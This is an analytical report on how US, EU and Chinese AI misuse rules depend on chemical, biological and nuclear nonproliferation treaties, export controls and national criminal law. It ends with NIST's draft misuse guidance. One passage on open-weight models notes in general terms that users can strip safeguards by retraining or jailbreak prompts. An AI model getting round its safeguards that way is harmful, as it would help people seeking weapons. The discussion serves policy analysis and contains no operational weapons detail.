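# How AI misuse rules in the United States, the EU and China rely on chemical, biological and nuclear nonproliferation law

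## What do the existing weapons treaties and export control rules require?

Nonproliferation law consists of the treaties, UN Security Council decisions, export rules and criminal statutes that governments use to try to stop the spread of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Its main international texts date from 1968 to 2004, and their drafters had factories, laboratories, cargoes and scientists in mind. In the 2020s, governments began writing rules for artificial intelligence (AI) developers. A misuse provision is a rule or guideline that asks these developers to keep their models from helping people cause serious deliberate harm. The United States, the European Union and China all have misuse provisions that mention weapons, which Western documents usually group as CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

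The AI misuse rules depend largely on older nonproliferation law for the meaning of their central terms, including what counts as a chemical or biological weapon. Three treaties bind states, and a Security Council resolution requires every state to police private persons as well. Informal groups of exporting countries draw up lists of sensitive goods, and national statutes turn all of this into duties for people and companies. The law applies to AI developers only through those statutes, so it helps to know what the statutes take from each earlier source and what they leave out.

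### The biological and chemical bans

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since March 1975, was the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. It has only fifteen articles. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lists 189 states parties. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists 190, after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025.

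Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention commits states never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. Article III bars them from transferring such weapons to anyone, or assisting, encouraging or inducing others to make or acquire them. Article IV requires each state to take the national measures needed to prohibit and prevent biological weapons work on its territory or anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. Article X commits states to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, but China and Western governments disagree about what this commitment means.

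Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention bans transfers of biological weapons to any recipient, but its ban on assistance covers only help to "any State, group of States or international organizations". Short summaries tend to omit this limit. UNODA's overview, for example, describes the article as an undertaking not to help "anyone" get biological weapons. The parties have since agreed at review conferences to read the article as also covering recipients below the level of the state, which narrows the gap. Article IV requires states to outlaw development, production, stockpiling, acquisition and retention at home, but it does not list helping somebody else to do these things.

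The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, is longer, more detailed and stricter on this point. Under Article I, a state may never develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain, transfer or use chemical weapons. It also may not assist, encourage or induce anyone, in any way, to do what the treaty forbids to a state. Article VII requires each state to impose the same prohibitions on private parties through criminal law. *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a summary by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which polices the treaty, specifies that these parties include natural and legal persons, meaning individuals and companies. The duty not to assist therefore applies to them too.

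Two other CWC articles protect peaceful uses of chemistry. Article VI confirms that states may make and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes, and in return requires them to declare relevant industrial sites and open them to inspection. Article XI, the counterpart of the BWC's Article X, commits states not to hamper peaceful trade and scientific exchange in chemistry.

### The general purpose criterion

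Almost everything that a biological or chemical weapons programme needs also has a lawful use, so a ban based on a list would be either too narrow or too broad. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore use a general purpose criterion, which bans any agent or chemical held for a hostile purpose, whether or not it appears on a list.

Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as published by the OPCW, chemical weapons include all toxic chemicals and their precursors, except those intended for permitted purposes, and only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control. A laboratory that keeps far more of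 a substance than research could use therefore fails the quantity test, even if it says the substance is for research. Article I of the BWC takes the same approach, covering any biological agent or toxin whose type or quantity goes beyond what peaceful work, such as preventing disease, can justify.

The CWC's definition of a toxic chemical is just as open-ended. It covers any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on life processes, regardless of origin or method of production. A substance that nobody had made when the CWC opened for signature in 1993 falls under the ban as soon as somebody makes it for use as a weapon, without any amendment to the treaty.

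The CWC also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what states must declare and inspectors must monitor. They don't define what the treaty bans, though readers often think they do. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use that were developed or used primarily as weapons, according to the *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for a student simulation run by the World Federation of United Nations Associations. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry does make in such quantities. Even a Schedule 3 chemical can be a weapon. The Australia Group (2026), a club of exporting governments described below, called for strict export controls on one such chemical after allegations that Russian forces had used it against Ukraine.

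### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. The treaty text, as published in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, gives these states different duties from all other parties. It does not ban nuclear weapons outright and has no general purpose criterion.

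Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars the five nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to any recipient, and from assisting, encouraging or inducing a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. Article II bars the non-nuclear-weapon states in the treaty from receiving, making or acquiring such weapons, and from seeking or accepting help in making them. Article III requires those states to accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. It also bars all parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply. Article IV preserves an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, along with the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information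 for that purpose.

Of the three treaties, the NPT does the least to stop private groups from getting help. Article I bans the five nuclear powers from helping other states get nuclear weapons, but it covers private groups only as possible recipients of the weapons themselves. The supply rule in Article III covers material and equipment but not know-how. The treaty also has no equivalent of Article VII of the CWC, which requires governments to pass criminal laws. The NPT's drafters were worried about governments, which was reasonable in 1968.

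### Inspectors, and their absence

The CWC has the most developed verification system. States send declarations to the OPCW, which inspects the declared sites and uses designated laboratories to analyse samples. Any party that doubts another's compliance can also request a challenge inspection, a surprise visit that the other party has no right to refuse. According to the white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), from China's State Council Information Office, China is the most inspected party and had received 701 on-site inspections by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial facilities.

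The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only of non-nuclear-weapon states, which include 26 of the 27 EU members, all except France. The United States and China have accepted IAEA safeguards on some of their civilian nuclear activity under separate agreements, but Article III does not oblige them to. The safeguards track physical nuclear material through the places where people produce, process and use it.

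The United States, the EU and China have all accepted the BWC's ban on biological weapons, but the convention has no inspectorate to check whether they comply. A party with a complaint can consult the others under Article V or, under Article VI, ask the Security Council to investigate, where the United States and China each hold a veto. States also file national reports on relevant activities, known as confidence-building measures. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, describe these reports as a way for states to show that they are implementing the convention in good faith, and treat a verification mechanism as something for the future.

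### Resolution 1540

By 2004 the UN Security Council was worried about terrorists and smugglers, whom the treaties covered only indirectly. It responded with *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, adopted unanimously under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Chapter VII lets the Council bind every member state, so no country had to sign or ratify the resolution.

The first paragraph of UN Security Council Resolution 1540 forbids states to give any form of support to non-state actors that try to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The second, which bears most directly on private conduct, requires every state to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit any non-state actor from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using such weapons. These laws must also prohibit attempting, assisting or financing any of these acts, or taking part as an accomplice. Governments must therefore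 criminalise private help with biological and nuclear weapons. Article IV of the BWC does not mention such help, and the NPT has no provision on it. The resolution defines a non-state actor as any individual or entity not acting under the lawful authority of a state, which includes software companies as well as terrorist groups.

The third paragraph obliges states to control "related materials" by accounting for them, guarding them physically, policing borders, and running export controls with penalties and end-user checks. Related materials are the materials, equipment and technology that a relevant treaty or multilateral arrangement covers, or that a state has put on its national control list. The inclusion of technology could help in applying the resolution to AI, but the third paragraph creates no export control duty for a new technology that no such treaty, arrangement or list covers.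 The duty to criminalise assistance, in the second paragraph, does not depend on any list.

States have considerable freedom in how they comply. They must have "appropriate effective" laws, but they decide what is appropriate. The Council only recognised that control lists are useful and called on states to draw them up when necessary. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the whole resolution "calls on" states to strengthen their controls. This understates the obligation, because the first three paragraphs all use binding language, in which the Council "decides" what states "shall" do. The ministry's wording is probably loose drafting rather than a legal position, since the white paper says China strictly implements the Council's resolutions.

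A committee of all the Council's members reviews implementation, mainly by reading reports from states, and has no inspectors. In 2022 the Council renewed the committee's mandate until 30 November 2032 (United Nations, *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons*, 2022).

The rules described above do not cover radiological weapons (the "R" in CBRN), which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The resolution's binding paragraphs cover only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and radioactive sources appear only in its preamble. Radiological weapons fall mostly under other instruments, such as the international convention on nuclear terrorism, which China has also joined.

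### Supplier regimes and control lists

The treaties forbid states to help weapons programmes abroad, but they give customs officers little guidance on which goods to inspect. Supplier regimes, which are informal groups of exporting states, provide that detail by agreeing on common control lists. These are published lists of items that cannot be exported without a licence. Most entries are dual-use items, meaning goods, software or technology with both civilian and weapons uses. *Multilateral regimes*, from Australia's Department of Defence, names four such groups. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, founded in 1974, and the Australia Group, founded in 1985 for chemical and biological items, matter most for weapons materials. The other two are the Missile Technology Control Regime, for delivery systems, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, for conventional arms and general dual-use goods.

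The Australia Group was formed after a UN investigation of chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq war found that precursors and equipment had come from several Western countries (Brockmann 2025, *The Australia Group at 40*). It has grown from 15 participants to 42 states and the EU. Participants make decisions by consensus and maintain five lists: chemical precursors; equipment for making chemicals; biological equipment; human and animal pathogens and toxins; and plant pathogens. Both equipment lists also cover related software and technology.

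The Australia Group has no treaty and no power over its participants. Its *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) are a template that each government promises to apply through its own law. A licensing officer who follows them considers the recipient's record, whether the stated use is plausible, the role of any middlemen and how effective the destination country's export controls are. The officer refuses the licence if the goods seem meant for a weapons programme or if there is a significant risk of diversion. Some rules guard against evasion, such as selling an uncontrolled machine mainly to transfer a controlled part inside it.

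The guidelines cover "tangible and intangible transfers". In an intangible transfer, no physical object crosses a border, as when an engineer emails a design file or explains a process to a foreign client over the phone. In export control law, "technology" generally means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. Sending that information abroad electronically can therefore require a licence, just as shipping the item can. Intangible transfers are harder to police because they don't pass through border checks, and licensing and enforcement experts were still discussing how to control them effectively at the group's 2026 meeting.

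Lists always lag behind what people can buy, so the guidelines add a catch-all control, which requires a licence for unlisted items when a weapons end use is known or suspected. If the authorities inform an exporter that an unlisted item may be intended for chemical or biological weapons, the exporter then needs permission. If the exporter is itself aware of such a purpose, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. The catch-all applies the logic of the general purpose criterion to trade law, because it can cover any item based on its intended purpose.

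Coordination is weaker for catch-alls than for lists, however. Under the group's no-undercut policy, when one participant refuses a licence for a listed item, the others consult it before approving an essentially identical sale. The policy does not cover refusals under a catch-all, so if one government blocks the sale of an unlisted product, a competitor in another participating country may be able to ship it without any consultation.

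### Who belongs to what

The United States, China and every EU member state are party to all three treaties. The EU itself cannot join them because only states can. Its role in the supplier regimes varies. Brockmann counts it as a full voting participant in the Australia Group, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, attends the Nuclear Suppliers Group only as an observer.

China takes part in the Nuclear Suppliers Group and says it helps revise the group's lists. It only "maintains contacts" with the Australia Group, in the words of the white paper. The World Trade Organization's guide *International export regulations and controls* does not list China as an Australia Group participant, but lists the United States and the EU as having joined in 1985.

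| | United States | EU member states | The EU itself | China | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BWC | Party | All are parties | Not a party | Party | No inspectorate; national reports, complaints to the Security Council |
| CWC | Party | All are parties | Not a party | Party | OPCW inspections |
| NPT | Party, as a nuclear-weapon state | All are parties, France as a nuclear-weapon state | Not a party | Party, as a nuclear-weapon state | IAEA inspections, compulsory only for non-nuclear-weapon states |
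| Resolution 1540 | Binding | Binding | Not a UN member | Binding | Committee reviews reports; no inspectors |
| Australia Group | Participant | All participate | Participant with a full vote | Not a participant | None; members exchange information |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Participant | All participate | European Commission observes | Participant | None; members exchange information |

China is not in the Australia Group, but it has its own Export Control Law, as well as dual-use regulations and a dual-use control list that have both been in force since December 2024. The group notes that many non-participants use its lists in their own systems. However, China does not take part in decisions to change the group's chemical and biological lists or in its exchange of information about refused exports. The United States, the EU and China all work from common lists for nuclear items, but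 China sets its own list for chemical and biological items.

### From the treaty to a company

The chemical weapons ban is the easiest to trace from treaty to private companies. In Article I of the CWC, the United States promises never to assist anyone, in any way, to make chemical weapons. That promise binds only the US government, but Article VII requires the government to impose the same prohibition on persons within its jurisdiction. Congress did so in 1998 with an implementing act, which made it a federal crime for any person knowingly to develop, produce, acquire, possess or use a chemical weapon, or to assist or induce someone else to do so. Companies count as persons under the act, and the ban applies on the same terms to a chemical trader, a university or a firm that trains AI models.

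China implements the same treaty duty through the Regulations on the Administration of Controlled Chemicals and the Criminal Law, both of which the State Council Information Office lists among the country's nonproliferation laws. In the EU, each member state writes its own criminal offence, so one treaty article becomes 27 national provisions. Export control is EU law and applies directly to exporters throughout the Union. The opening note of the control list in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) names the CWC and all four supplier regimes as its sources, and the regulation in force since 2021 uses the same method. An entry that the Australia Group agrees on can become a legal duty for EU companies, but only after the EU has amended its own list.

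If a government leaves a treaty requirement out of its statute, nobody can enforce that requirement against a company, and a company does not break the law by ignoring it. Other states or the OPCW can raise the omission with the government.

The national rules also differ in what triggers them, which matters greatly to AI developers. Criminal offences usually require knowledge or intent, but an exporter who ships an item on a control list without a licence is in breach regardless of either, even if the buyer is a hospital. Catch-all controls depend on what the exporter knows or what the authorities have told it. A traditional exporter of chemicals or laboratory equipment has a limited number of customers, asks them for end-use statements and can look them up. A company that offers a chatbot to millions of people knows very little about each user's purpose, so rules that depend on knowledge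 will seldom apply to it unless someone has given it a specific warning.

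## Do the weapons bans already cover help given by an AI model?

Under the general purpose criterion, whether the chemical and biological weapons bans cover an agent or chemical depends on what someone intends to do with it, however it was designed or made. A pathogen designed with an AI model is therefore still a banned weapon if someone means to use it as one. It is less clear whether the bans also cover the model's help, because that depends on who is helping whom and what the helper knows.

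### The argument from purpose

*The INTENT Framework*, a paper by Bijl, Cürük and Ding, argues that the BWC needs no new definition to deal with AI, because purpose rather than technology decides what counts as a biological weapon. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security non-profit, published the paper in November 2025. It applies this reasoning to pathogens designed by AI, to automated laboratories and to large language models (the systems behind chatbots) that make weapons development easier. In all these cases somebody still has to use a biological agent, and the BWC covers any agent meant for hostile use.

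*The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Alexanian, Berman and colleagues, 2026) sets out the legal reasoning in more detail. The paper is about synthetic DNA and RNA, which companies make to order from digital sequences, but most steps in its argument apply equally well to AI. It starts from the text of the BWC, which covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production". At the Seventh Review Conference, the parties agreed that Article I applies to all scientific and technological developments in the life sciences and other relevant fields. The rules of treaty interpretation also favour reading such general terms in light of later technology. Finally, the paper cites the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion that the law on the use of force applies to all weapons, regardless of their technology.

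A 2025 policy brief from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a network of research institutes, likewise concludes that a chemical weapons programme violates the CWC whether or not it uses AI.

NTI's *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), written for the same competition as the INTENT paper, takes the opposite view, that technology is outpacing the BWC's definition. It proposes expanding the treaty to cover harm to infrastructure and "cyber-biothreats". Its objection mainly concerns unusual kinds of attack, so it does little to weaken the case that the BWC covers an ordinary pathogen produced with AI advice.

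The argument from purpose has a more serious limit. It covers only the weapon, and a language model is not a microbe, a toxin or a toxic chemical. Both treaties also ban certain equipment, but only equipment designed for use with such weapons, which a general-purpose chatbot is not. If the bans cover a model's help at all, they do so through their clauses on assistance.

Article III of the BWC and Article I of the CWC both forbid states to assist "in any way". That wording is broad enough to include advice, and neither treaty distinguishes a person's advice from advice generated by software. The CWC's clause covers help to anyone, while the BWC's covers only help to states and international organisations. Both clauses bind governments, so a company's legal obligations depend on national law.

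### A state uses a model in its weapons programme

A government whose scientists use an AI model to develop a chemical or biological weapon breaches Article I of the relevant treaty, just as it would if they had used a textbook. For nuclear weapons, the answer depends on the country. The United States, China and France would not breach the NPT by using AI to design their own weapons. Any other EU government could arguably breach the treaty's ban on seeking help just by having its scientists ask a model about making a bomb.

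The supplier's position depends on whether it is a government or a company. A government that gives another state a model for use in a chemical or biological weapons programme breaches the assistance clauses. If the scientists sign up for a commercial chatbot, the company's home state has probably not assisted anybody, because international law does not normally treat a private company's conduct as the state's own. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, a legal article, argues that a state can also be responsible before it deploys an AI system, if it fails to make sure during development or purchase that the system complies with international law. That argument would matter for a model that a defence ministry commissions, but much less for a consumer product.

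It would be hard to catch a government doing this. According to the EU consortium's brief, the CWC's verification tools work best once a programme has to fill munitions, store them and train troops. AI design work comes before all of these stages. The brief also says that the few grams or kilograms needed for an assassination leave little to detect, and it describes how a state could set up a shell company that claims to use AI for drug discovery.

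A state could also claim that its work has a permitted purpose. The CWC allows riot control agents for law enforcement but not as a method of warfare. According to the brief, some states may use AI to develop incapacitating agents while presenting the work as riot control or pharmaceutical research. Ghionis (2025), in a paper published by the OPCW, calls this kind of problem "creeping legitimisation" and warns that some AI applications may blur the line between permitted and prohibited activities. The ban would still apply to a state that lied about its purpose, but other governments would find it harder to prove that it had lied.

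### A private user asks a model for help

A private user who makes a chemical or biological weapon breaks the national criminal law that the treaties and Resolution 1540 oblige governments to pass. Producing a toxin is the same offence whether the help came from a chatbot or a book. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, advises that each BWC party must pass criminal laws for its territory and should apply them to its nationals abroad. According to the EU consortium's brief, all EU member states already have laws against developing chemical and biological weapons.

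It is less clear whether the law covers a user who only asks an AI model for help. Resolution 1540 requires states to criminalise attempts, but national courts decide when preparation becomes an attempt, and typing a few questions may not qualify. It is also hard to infer a user's purpose from a single question. The brief points out that someone who asks how to spray pesticide more efficiently could be a farmer or a terrorist.

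In a German case from 2018 that the brief describes, an Islamic State supporter with no laboratory experience made small amounts of ricin, a plant toxin, by following instructions that contacts in Tunisia had sent him through a messaging service. The authorities arrested him before he could attack anyone. The people who sent the instructions could have faced prosecution as accomplices if they knew what he was planning. The brief points out that an AI system could in principle have given him similar instructions. His own offence would have been the same, but he would have been the only one to prosecute, because a model can't commit a crime and the company that runs it usually doesn't know what a particular user intends.

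A company loses this protection once its staff know that a particular customer is trying to make a chemical weapon. If they keep serving that customer, they may be knowingly assisting, which is a crime under the US implementing act.

### A developer releases a capable model with no hostile intent

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4. The online essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* reports that the company could not rule out that the model might "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. Anthropic kept the model on its own servers, behind safeguards. The essay discusses what would happen if a developer published a comparable open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that a developer cannot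 recall such a model after release, and that users can bypass its safeguards by retraining it or finding prompts that defeat them. That report found no commonly adopted standards for when developers should release advanced models openly.

Suppose a developer publishes such a model for ordinary commercial reasons and a stranger uses it to make a chemical weapon. The stranger commits a crime, but the developer has not breached the treaties. The developer is also unlikely to be an accomplice, because criminal law usually requires an accomplice to know about the specific crime, not just that some user might do harm. The threshold varies between legal systems, and some punish conscious risk-taking. Export controls may apply whatever the developer intended, but they regulate transfers to foreigners and do not set how safe a model must be. If the developer's government had no part in the release,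 the government has not assisted anybody either.

The weapons bans forbid hostile purposes, but they don't legally require the maker of a general tool to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm (a duty of care). The closest treaty rule, on types and quantities, doesn't depend on proof of a hostile plan, but no treaty has an equivalent rule for what a model can do, such as requiring a developer to show that a model's skill in virology is proportionate to its peaceful uses.

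Specialists in both fields have noticed that intent is too narrow a test. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of its scientific advisers, warns that misuse can also come from lack of awareness, insufficient expertise or over-reliance on automated outputs. The group's recommendations are for the OPCW itself and include monitoring AI, engaging with leading developers and building the capacity to evaluate risks. These steps could help the OPCW notice a dangerous release, but they put no legal duty on the developer.

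Bijl and colleagues concede that malicious intent is almost impossible to prove. Under their INTENT framework, auditors would grade biological research and production facilities on four indicators, including negligence. The average score would place each facility in one of four tiers, and the worst tier could justify an international investigation even without direct proof of hostile intent. If states accepted it, the framework would narrow the gap for laboratories, but it wouldn't cover an AI developer with no laboratory, and the auditors and evaluation protocols it needs don't exist yet.

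This problem existed before chatbots. *A Dangerous Loophole* (2021) proposed a new interpretation of the BWC to deal with potentially deadly biological research by scientists who may have no hostile purpose.

### Could the treaties oblige states to regulate AI developers?

A defender of the treaties could reply that the missing duty falls on governments. Article IV of the BWC requires governments to take "any necessary measures" to prevent the development of biological weapons. If AI models make such weapons easier to develop, restricting the models may be one of those measures.

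Alexanian and colleagues argue that states must control who gets synthetic DNA because it can become part of a weapon. The controls must also leave peaceful biology alone, as Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention requires, so they must separate lawful customers from dangerous ones. Alexanian and colleagues recommend that suppliers screen both the ordered sequence and the customer. AI developers can similarly filter requests and verify users who want access to sensitive capabilities. The analogy is imperfect because a DNA supplier ships a physical material that the treaty may cover directly, while a model supplies information or designs.

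The three main texts also support the argument to different degrees. The BWC's duty to prevent does not mention assistance. Article VII of the CWC covers assistance but only requires states to prohibit conduct, and a ban on knowingly helping a poisoner does not require anyone to test a model before release. Article VI goes further and requires states to take the "necessary measures to ensure" that people use toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes. But that duty concerns chemicals, and a government would have to argue that it extends to software for designing them.

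Resolution 1540 probably offers the best basis for covering help given by an AI model. Alexanian and colleagues read the specific controls in its third paragraph, such as border checks and export licences, as examples, not a complete list. If they are right, a government could count rules for AI developers among its domestic controls even though no control list mentions AI models.

Some lawyers derive a duty to regulate from other branches of international law. The Geneva Conventions require states to "ensure respect" for the law of war, and *Military AI and Common Article 1* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that this obliges them to take all reasonable measures against foreseeable violations, from the design of an AI system onwards. *'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2024) examines similar due diligence duties in the use of AI. If the word "prevent" in the BWC is read the same way, a government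 would have to act once it could foresee that models would help with weapons. This reading is plausible, but the Geneva Conventions are different treaties, and the analogy does not settle what the BWC requires.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by two law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argues more broadly that states must regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. The professors base this duty on the right to life and the precautionary principle, under which governments should act against grave risks before the science is certain. The duty would include making rules for developers, but it does not depend on the weapons treaties. The argument also requires accepting precaution as a general principle of international law, which is disputed.

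Several writers think the existing law falls short. Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, argues that Resolution 1540 seems to exclude dual-use AI, because its provisions concern applications made specifically for proliferation, and that the Security Council should widen it. The claim about exclusion seems too strong, because most of the items that states must control under the resolution are dual-use. Still, the resolution does not name AI models, and it is uncertain whether its general duties extend to them.

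Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, also calls for a revised or additional resolution, noting that the current one does not mention AI. That study is mostly about drones and other autonomous weapons and explicitly excludes AI's role in improving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so it says little about whether a government must regulate a chatbot that gives advice on pathogens. *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, is more relevant. It argues that digital information and remote services have outpaced the language of the BWC, and that countries' uneven adherence to Resolution 1540 leaves gaps in oversight.

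Government practice is also evidence against a strict duty. According to Alexanian and colleagues, every state known to host gene synthesis companies controls exports of some genetic material, but few expressly control its transfer at home. The United States, France and Britain do, while China's domestic list does not specify genetic material. If most governments do not think the BWC obliges them to control synthetic DNA within their borders, they are unlikely to think it obliges them to control AI models. The Security Council committee that oversees Resolution 1540 has not pressed them to act. In a 2024 piece quoted by the EU consortium, Thomas Wuchte, a former US coordinator for the resolution, wrote that the committee had been reluctant to discuss extending trade controls to new technologies.

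The treaties probably require governments to consider AI when they decide how to prevent weapons development, but they do not specify which measures to take. If a government knew that models were helping people make biological weapons and did nothing, its inaction would be hard to defend under Article IV. But a government could reasonably claim to have complied if it relied on criminal law and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, without regulating model developers.

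### Why AI misuse provisions exist anyway

Making these weapons and knowingly assisting with them are already crimes, but safeguards from AI developers are still useful because criminal law mostly applies to people with a hostile purpose, and often only after they have acted on it. A misuse provision applies earlier, to the developer, and does not require proof of what a user wants. It can call for tests of every capable model before release, even though nearly all of the model's users will be harmless.

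The case for acting early depends on whether models give meaningful help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that general-purpose AI systems can give detailed instructions relevant to biological and chemical weapons, simplify technical procedures and troubleshoot laboratory errors. Much of the information was already online, but AI lets novices find and understand it faster than they could with internet searches alone. The report also found that safeguards had improved but remained imperfect.

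The EU consortium's January 2025 brief advised the EU to prepare a framework but wait before adding further rules, because there were no real cases of AI-assisted chemical weapons to learn from and early regulation might be ineffective or harm European companies. This advice suggests that its author did not think the CWC already required such rules. Experts on a panel documented in *Panelists' Recommendations*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), preferred to start sooner. One proposed voluntary codes of conduct for AI professionals, and another proposed a safety framework with guidelines on developers' responsibilities. Both were asking BWC members to create new norms for developers rather than enforce existing ones.

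Waiting is less risky for a model that stays on a company's servers, because the company can tighten its safeguards or withdraw access when it discovers a problem. The developer of an open-weight model has to take precautions before publishing it.

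## How do US AI misuse provisions use existing weapons law?

US misuse provisions make very little use of weapons law. The most detailed federal guidance doesn't mention the BWC or the CWC and leaves "chemical weapon" and "biological weapon" undefined. Binding laws in California and New York also leave these terms undefined. The federal criminal statutes that implement the two treaties do define them, and those statutes apply to AI developers as they do to anyone else. Nuclear weapons are different because a 1954 secrecy law covers the information itself and largely determines who can test a model.

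### The NIST draft

The most detailed US misuse provision is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), a set of voluntary guidelines. The U.S. AI Safety Institute published the second draft in January 2025. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. The guidelines ask developers to anticipate how people might misuse a planned model, test it, add safeguards before release, monitor for misuse afterwards and disclose what they have done.

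President Biden's 2023 executive order provides the central definition, which is of a "dual-use foundation model". This is a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public safety. One example is a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons. The definition is based on the model's capabilities, unlike the general purpose criterion, which is based on a person's intent. The glossary defines twelve terms, none of which is a type of weapon.

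Appendix D applies the guidelines to chemical and biological misuse. The draft does not mention the BWC, the CWC or the Australia Group. The word "treaties" appears once, in advice that laboratory studies of how much a model helps people with practical work should comply with all applicable oversight frameworks, policies, treaties and regulations.

The draft also mentions export controls once, among the rules that may limit what evaluators can disclose about their tests. Its example is Category XIV of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which covers toxic agents on the US munitions list. The draft does not mention the Commerce Control List, even though another part of the Commerce Department maintains it. The United States applies most of the Australia Group's lists through the Commerce Control List.

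In both passages, the older law restricts the people who test models. A company that made a dangerous agent to check its model's instructions could itself break the law. The draft recommends harmless substitutes for such experiments. According to a summary by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024), an October 2024 national security memorandum told federal agencies to plan classified tests of whether AI models could worsen biological threats. The plan had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for the development of offensive capabilities. The BWC makes this precaution sensible, since a government that secretly studies how AI can help with pathogens may appear to other governments to be preparing a weapon.

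The draft also treats existing controls as part of the risk calculation. It advises developers to estimate marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do without it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that controls on physical dual-use materials may affect real-world risk much more than the model does. It also lists international norms and the fear of being identified as deterrents. This is a reasonable way to use weapons law, but the draft offers no method for measuring how well the controls work. That is a serious omission for a developer with users in many countries, because enforcement varies so much from country to country.

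For more specific guidance, the draft relies on two domestic policies from 2024. One covers oversight of work on pathogens that could cause pandemics and of dual-use research of concern, meaning legitimate biology that somebody could misuse to cause serious harm. The institute suggests that developers build on existing frameworks for assessing such research. It also uses the agents described in the policy to identify one type of dangerous design task. The other policy covers the screening of synthetic DNA orders. The institute treats this screening as a safeguard that developers can help strengthen.

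Appendix D sorts model capabilities by the balance between their legitimate and harmful uses. Integrating scientific knowledge counts as "mixed dual-use", help with laboratory work as "high-impact dual-use", and help with turning an agent into a weapon as "predominantly harmful". The suggested access rules get stricter at each level, from basic identity checks to proof of institutional affiliation to highly restricted access.

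The CWC's schedules follow a similar logic, but they supplement a general ban, which the draft lacks. The draft leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable, so a developer could follow the process carefully and still release a model that a government would consider too dangerous.

The draft goes further than the treaties in one respect, because it suggests that organisations also consider accidental harm by researchers who lack safety expertise or oversight. This voluntary advice covers much of the care that the weapons bans do not require.

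### What became of the draft

NIST invited comments on its draft *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) until 15 March 2025. A year later, its page on the draft still mentioned no final version. NIST has since published AI 800-4, in the same numbered series, which reviews current practices and challenges.

The draft's chemical and biological guidance relied most heavily on three domestic texts, and in less than four months President Trump had withdrawn or ordered changes to all of them. He rescinded Biden's executive order five days after NIST released the draft. According to the Congressional Research Service, an order he issued in May 2025 directed the White House science office to revise or replace the other two texts, the 2024 biology policies.

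The treaties and criminal statutes did not change in that time, so if the draft had used their definitions, its description of a weapon would not have depended on who was president. The institute still had a good reason to use the domestic research policies, because Article I of the BWC doesn't specify which laboratory skills a developer should test. The institute could have used the treaties to define the weapons and the research policies to choose the tests.

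### Federal policy since 2025

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to a House Science Committee hearing document (2026), its tasks include unclassified evaluations of national security risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. By November 2026 it had been renamed again, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same three examples of risk. Nuclear weapons are not among them, probably because much of the relevant information is classified.

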